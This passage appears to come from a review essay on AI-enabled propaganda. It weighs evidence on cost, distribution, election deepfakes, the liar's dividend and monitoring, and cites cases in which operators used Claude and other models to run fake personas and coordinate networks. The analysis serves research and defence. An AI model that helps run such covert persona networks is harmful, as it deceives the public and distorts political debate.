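Independent checks were easier in 2021. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations between 2019 and 2024, many using data from platforms. When X announced in 2026 that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, it released far less data. DiResta points out that only about 200 of the accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy, and that X gave no engagement figures. Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found that the network had essentially no audience. Without such work, readers of X's announcement could easily have mistaken the number of accounts for a measure of influence.

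### Could AI solve the distribution problem too?

A propagandist who saves money on writing can spend it on reaching people. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues noted in their PNAS Nexus paper on the GPT-3 experiment that the savings could pay for accounts and websites. Suppose a campaign spends 30% of a $1 million budget on content. If AI cuts that cost by 80%, the campaign saves $240,000 and can increase its other spending from $700,000 to $940,000, or by 34%. If content takes up only 10% of the budget, the same percentage cut lets other spending rise by just 9%. Musser's warning that accounts often cost more than the writing suggests that many campaigns are closer to the second case.

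Spending more on distribution does not bring proportionally more readers, because platforms may delete the new accounts. But money can pay for longer-lasting assets, such as a credible-looking institute that a journalist may eventually quote. The International Burke Institute claimed famous scholars as its experts and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a check of 36 articles on the institute's site, which found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT wrote only promotional posts for the institute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that the institute had listed some of the Council's own experts without their consent, and treats the infrastructure as more significant than the small audience.

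Goldstein's research contains stronger evidence that AI content can reach an audience. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The pages had a median of about 81,000 followers, and their images received hundreds of millions of engagements. One post had 40 million views and was among the 20 most-viewed on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Facebook's algorithm showed the images to people who did not follow the pages, and many commenters did not seem to realise they were AI-generated.

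These pages did not need an existing audience for every post, because the algorithm supplied one. This weakens any claim that easily made content never reaches people on its own. However, DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that had already posted many AI images, so we can't tell from their figures how many similar pages failed. The owners also seemed to want money or attention, so they could post whatever people clicked on. A propagandist has a particular message to spread, and political argument may not spread as well as a striking picture. The danger is that someone could build a following with harmless images and then switch to propaganda, or buy a page that already has a following. One of the pages in "No Bell" was called "Farmtown5" before it became "Kenya Watchtower".

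AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could run accounts as well as write for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes an early case in which a firm that sold influence campaigns used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on X and Facebook, and to decide when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of their posts went viral, but the firm seemed to care more about building long-term relationships.

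Newer systems need even less human help. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on freely available Chinese models. According to US officials and security researchers, hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages. The campaigns were crude, but they show that the work of running a network can now be automated.

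Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science, that groups of such agents could join online communities, adapt to what members say and create a false impression of consensus. These groups could also build an audience, because agents that befriend real users could gain followers over months, and agents that promote one another's posts might lead a platform's algorithm to show those posts to other users. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) found some support for the second possibility in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, which simulated a social network. Agents that knew only which others shared their goal coordinated almost as closely as agents that planned together. But the simulation's ordinary users were also language models, so the study cannot show whether real people would pay attention.

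## The 2024 elections and the balance between alarm and complacency

More than 60 countries prepared to hold elections in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. In a World Economic Forum survey, 1,400 experts, officials and business people ranked false information as the greatest short-term risk facing the world, according to Brookings' *Are concerns about digital disinformation and elections overblown?*. Goldstein advised people that year to "rightsize" the threat. In their June essay, Goldstein and DiResta warned that exaggeration could convince voters that there were "trolls behind every post", or that even a very poor hostile campaign had cost its target the election. They also warned companies that if they played down the threat or employed nobody to look for it, trolls would keep gaining followers.

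Goldstein does not seem to have published a judgment since then on AI's role in the 2024 elections. He and DiResta wrote a Foreign Policy article about US efforts to disrupt Russian operations, and he wrote for Tech Policy Press about five networks of fake accounts that Meta found. CSET's short summaries of the two pieces do not mention AI. In the McCourt School interview, which came after the November 2025 US National Security Strategy, DiResta answered the question about generative AI, while Goldstein spoke about trust and policy. None of this indicates that he has changed his mind.

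### What studies of 2024 found

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested these fears in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, which Wired magazine had collected from around the world, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read typed messages to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams using fake videos of politicians, leaving 35 deceptive political uses.

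Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The most famous was a robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. A human impersonator could have done the same job, and using AI saved a trivial amount compared with the $6 million fine that followed.

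The fine may help explain why so many people used AI openly. The 2025 paper *Generative Propaganda*, which is separate from the DC Weekly study of the same name, found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, to limit legal and reputational risk. The paper contrasts this explanation with the usual ones about cost and distribution. The explanation probably applies much less to foreign operators, who have little reason to fear an American court.

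Older methods were also far more common than AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a News Literacy Project count in which misinformation about the US election used "cheap fakes" (crude edits or real footage with a false description) seven times as often as AI. In Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. The security researcher Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

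Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the list may be missing many entries, though a German Marshall Fund list that began in September 2023 had only 133. AI-written posts from fake accounts are especially easy to miss. In July 2024 the US Justice Department disrupted an AI-enabled Russian network of nearly 1,000 accounts on X, which would appear only once, if at all, in a list of incidents. Such a list also doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. The cost comparison considers only one item at a time. A few hundred dollars is little for one recording, but a thousand different recordings at $300 each would cost $300,000, compared with $1,000 at the magician's price.

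By the summer of 2024, Brookings had found little evidence that foreign operations using AI had meaningfully affected any election. It offered three possible explanations, all of which may be partly true: people had overestimated the threat, governments and civil society had prepared well, or Russia had become better at hiding its role. Brookings also suggested that public alarm might have made people harder to deceive. If that is right, some of the alarm was useful, and Goldstein's claim that hype does harm needs to be qualified.

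### The harm from hype and the harm from neglect

Goldstein's most specific argument about hype is that the more people hear about realistic fakes, the easier it becomes for a politician to claim that a real recording is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake the "liar's dividend". Goldstein and Lohn (2024), in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend*, note that 85% of Americans polled in August 2023 were concerned about misleading deepfakes.

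Goldstein and Andrew Lohn, a colleague at CSET, examined what a politician stands to gain or lose by falsely claiming that a video is fake. They proposed social norms against such claims, technology that records where a video came from, and better public judgment. A reliable record of a video's origin, for example, would make the lie more likely to be exposed, while a strong norm would make exposure more damaging. They found no single measure that would solve the problem.

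Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with over 15,000 Americans, who read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw a politician's response. Calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician when the report was in writing, but had little effect when it was on video. It also did not reduce general trust in the media. The video result is reassuring, but may not last as convincing AI video becomes common. The experiments mainly tested the politicians' excuses, and do not show that public warnings about AI make those excuses more believable, which is the part of the argument about hype.

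Politicians have tried to dismiss real images and recordings as fake. During the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated. But he had also questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017, before generative AI was widely available, so the tactic does not depend on it.

Goldstein and DiResta illustrated the danger of neglect with a case from Bangladesh. In May 2024, a day before OpenAI announced the five campaigns it had disrupted, Meta reported removing a network that seemed connected to a Bangladeshi political party and targeted the country's own public. The network had 3.4 million followers across 98 pages. Goldstein and DiResta predicted that it would get little attention because no adversary of the United States was running it.

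The follower count may include fake accounts and may count people more than once if they followed several pages. Goldstein and DiResta also did not say that the network used AI, so the case is evidence about covert networks in general. But it shows that such a network can build a large following before a platform removes it, and a network with that following could use a language model to much greater effect than the ones OpenAI had caught.

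### A test for whether misuse is likely

Both mistakes come partly from confusing different kinds of evidence. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about the potential misuse of an AI system: whether it can do the harmful task at all (plausibility), how well it does it (performance), and whether anyone uses it that way (observed use). The table applies these questions to propaganda.

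| Stage | Evidence on propaganda | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | GPT-2 and GPT-3 could write usable political text | Better instructions or added tools may reveal further abilities |
| Performance | GPT-3's articles persuaded readers nearly as well as real propaganda | Participants had to read the articles, and ordinary users do not |
| Observed use | AI companies have caught propagandists using their models | Operators who escape detection may differ from those who do not |

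At the performance stage, Goldstein and Sastry recommend comparing a system with the tools people already have. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions adds little risk if a simple web search gives the same ones. They also describe a field experiment in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. This result is more relevant than a survey about persuasion to someone trying to fake public pressure on a politician, and the letters needed no audience beyond the legislator's office.

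Observing how a technology is used matters because experts often wrongly predict who will misuse it and how. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Dark Clark's operators also used ChatGPT in an unexpected way, mostly for internal reports.

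By this test, people are already misusing language models for propaganda. But the framework covers only how likely misuse is and, according to CSET's summary, leaves the severity of the harm to other research. Most disagreement about AI propaganda is now about severity. The framework also deals mainly with people using AI, so it gives less guidance on the autonomous agents that Iran and China have begun to run.

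### Sceptics and alarmists

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case that the fears are overblown in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argue that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Plenty of it is already free online, yet the average user sees very little, and a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of it. More supply would matter only if many people wanted false stories and couldn't find them. They add that AI could also improve reliable news. Because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to outweigh this improvement.

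Simon, Altay and Mercier cite the 2023 report by Goldstein and his co-authors as an example of the worry that AI will improve the quality of misinformation, but they share Goldstein's concern that excessive warnings can reduce trust in accurate news. Their argument is strong against the fear of a flood of false articles but weaker against concerns about influence operations, which may use true stories or harass a single critic. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies, and it does not cover the Bangladeshi network. They set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". The chatbot experiments have since made the idea less speculative, though none tested a covert campaign.

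Kapoor and Narayanan accept the argument about demand and add one about cost. In *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* (2023), they wrote that generative AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", and that distribution had always been the bottleneck. Their strongest evidence is that the waves of AI misinformation people expected after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and after Meta released LLaMA in 2023 never came. Similar worries are much older than AI. A 1912 bill in the US Congress would have made it a crime to edit a person's photograph without consent.

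Goldstein agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about distribution, but the 2023 report also predicted new tactics, and the chatbot experiments support him on that point. Kapoor and Narayanan say that watermarking and tracing the origin of AI content are "barking up the wrong tree" as remedies, whereas Goldstein and Lohn recommend technology for tracing content. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a record of a genuine video's origin could still disprove a politician's claim that it is fake, even though labels on AI content will not stop people believing false stories they like.

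The larger disagreement is about the future. Kapoor and Narayanan do not think effective AI disinformation is just a matter of time, because better tools do not increase demand for disinformation. Goldstein and Sastry warn that how people use today's systems may not predict how they will use later ones. That gives Goldstein a reason to keep watching for misuse even after an election with little of it.

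Brett J. Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University think the new threat has already arrived. They studied internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese state, and wrote about them in the New York Times in August 2025. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived, Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) quotes their call for researchers to study "urgently" how AI, open-source intelligence and influence campaigns are converging. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes Brett Goldstein calling the threat "a whole new level of gray zone conflict", meaning hostile acts short of war.

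The two men discussed the documents with DiResta on a Lawfare podcast, *The GoLaxy Revelations* (2025). The documents cover operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. They also describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that gathers data daily, builds psychological profiles and generates personas designed to survive detection. The best argument for alarm is that GoLaxy combined all of these functions. An analysis of the cost of writing a post would miss most of what such a system does, since profiles help operators choose whom to approach and durable personas have time to gain followers.

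The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do, some evidence of what it did, and little evidence of how well its system worked. The podcast guests discussed how hard it is to measure the effect. Axios notes that Chinese propaganda has historically struggled to win engagement abroad, and in the British chatbot experiments, giving a model personal information about its target added very little to its persuasiveness. GoLaxy's system may still have been effective, but the claim that it is a new kind of threat rests on its design, not on measured results.

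The Vanderbilt team has since broadened its warning. The Cipher Brief's *What Beijing Calls Open, Washington Should Call an Operation* (2026) predicts the largest influence operation in history and says "the world will download it", referring to freely available Chinese AI. Unlike GoLaxy's fake personas, this AI would reach people who had sought it out.

### Open advertising and covert operations in the 2026 midterms

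American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). That puts the 2024 total at about $62,000 or less. So Goldstein and Sastry were right to warn against projecting from early use, at least for how often campaigns would use AI.

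The $187 million figure is weak evidence about covert propaganda, though, because it measures what campaigns spent to put advertisements in front of an audience, which AI does not make free. The sponsor of an advertisement is also usually identifiable, even when the use of AI is not. Fortune reported in October that more than 70% of 220 political videos made at least partly with AI did not disclose it. An undisclosed deepfake from a known campaign can mislead voters badly, but the remedy is a rule for advertisers, whereas finding a hidden foreign operator takes investigators. Even rules for open use are hard to write, because governments struggle to separate political expression from deception, as Badgi (2026) points out in *Deepfakes Are Dominating Global Elections, and Regulation Is Playing Catch-Up*.

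The Texas Senate race also had a covert case. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. The video had links to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims to users. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the video in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

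Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections. A propagandist whose story gets into a chatbot's answers needs no followers, and the answer may seem more credible than a post from a stranger. This is a more serious problem for Goldstein's argument about distribution than the advertising. However, a voter would normally have to ask about Talarico to get the false answer, and Brandt's case concerns the credibility chatbots can lend a story, not a measured effect on the vote.

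Votes may also be the wrong thing to measure. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University tracked invented stories about President Zelensky from the Russian campaign Storm-1516 through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now rarely try to change beliefs and instead try to change what people talk about. Someone who searches for a false story has at least noticed it, even if they then decide it is false, so searches are better evidence of reach than follower counts.

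### Goldstein's remedies and the retreat from monitoring

Goldstein and DiResta want AI companies to report misuse regularly and share data with outside researchers, who could check the companies' claims. Researchers who also had data from social media platforms could connect what a propagandist asked a model to write with who read it. They would need both sources because AI companies usually can't see the readers and platforms often can't see how the text was made. Goldstein and DiResta also want platforms to keep looking for covert networks, and users to point out fakes to one another, as some Facebook users already did with AI-generated images.

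In the later McCourt School interview, Goldstein said that removing accounts from one platform generally won't stop an operation, because its operators move to platforms that are unwilling or unable to track them. He therefore asked policymakers to tailor their response to each channel and to support research by companies, universities and independent investigators.

AI companies have moved in the direction Goldstein wanted. OpenAI still publishes threat reports, and Anthropic publishes them too. DiResta cites a September 2026 Anthropic report in her account of Iranian propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. But the companies still decide what to release, and outsiders may get little. X, for example, disclosed only limited information about its 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts.

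In 2025, the Trump administration disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, closed the State Department office that countered foreign information campaigns and cut back the center that Brandt had led. Officials argued that some of this work had helped to suppress Americans' speech. Oxford Analytica's *AI has enhanced China’s US disinformation campaigns* contrasts China's improved operations with Washington's reduced ability to counter them. Platforms have also cut the teams that looked for covert networks, and cooperation between companies, researchers and government has broken down, according to the Lawfare podcast on GoLaxy. With fewer people looking, a drop in reported operations could mean that propagandists are doing less or that more of their work is going undetected.
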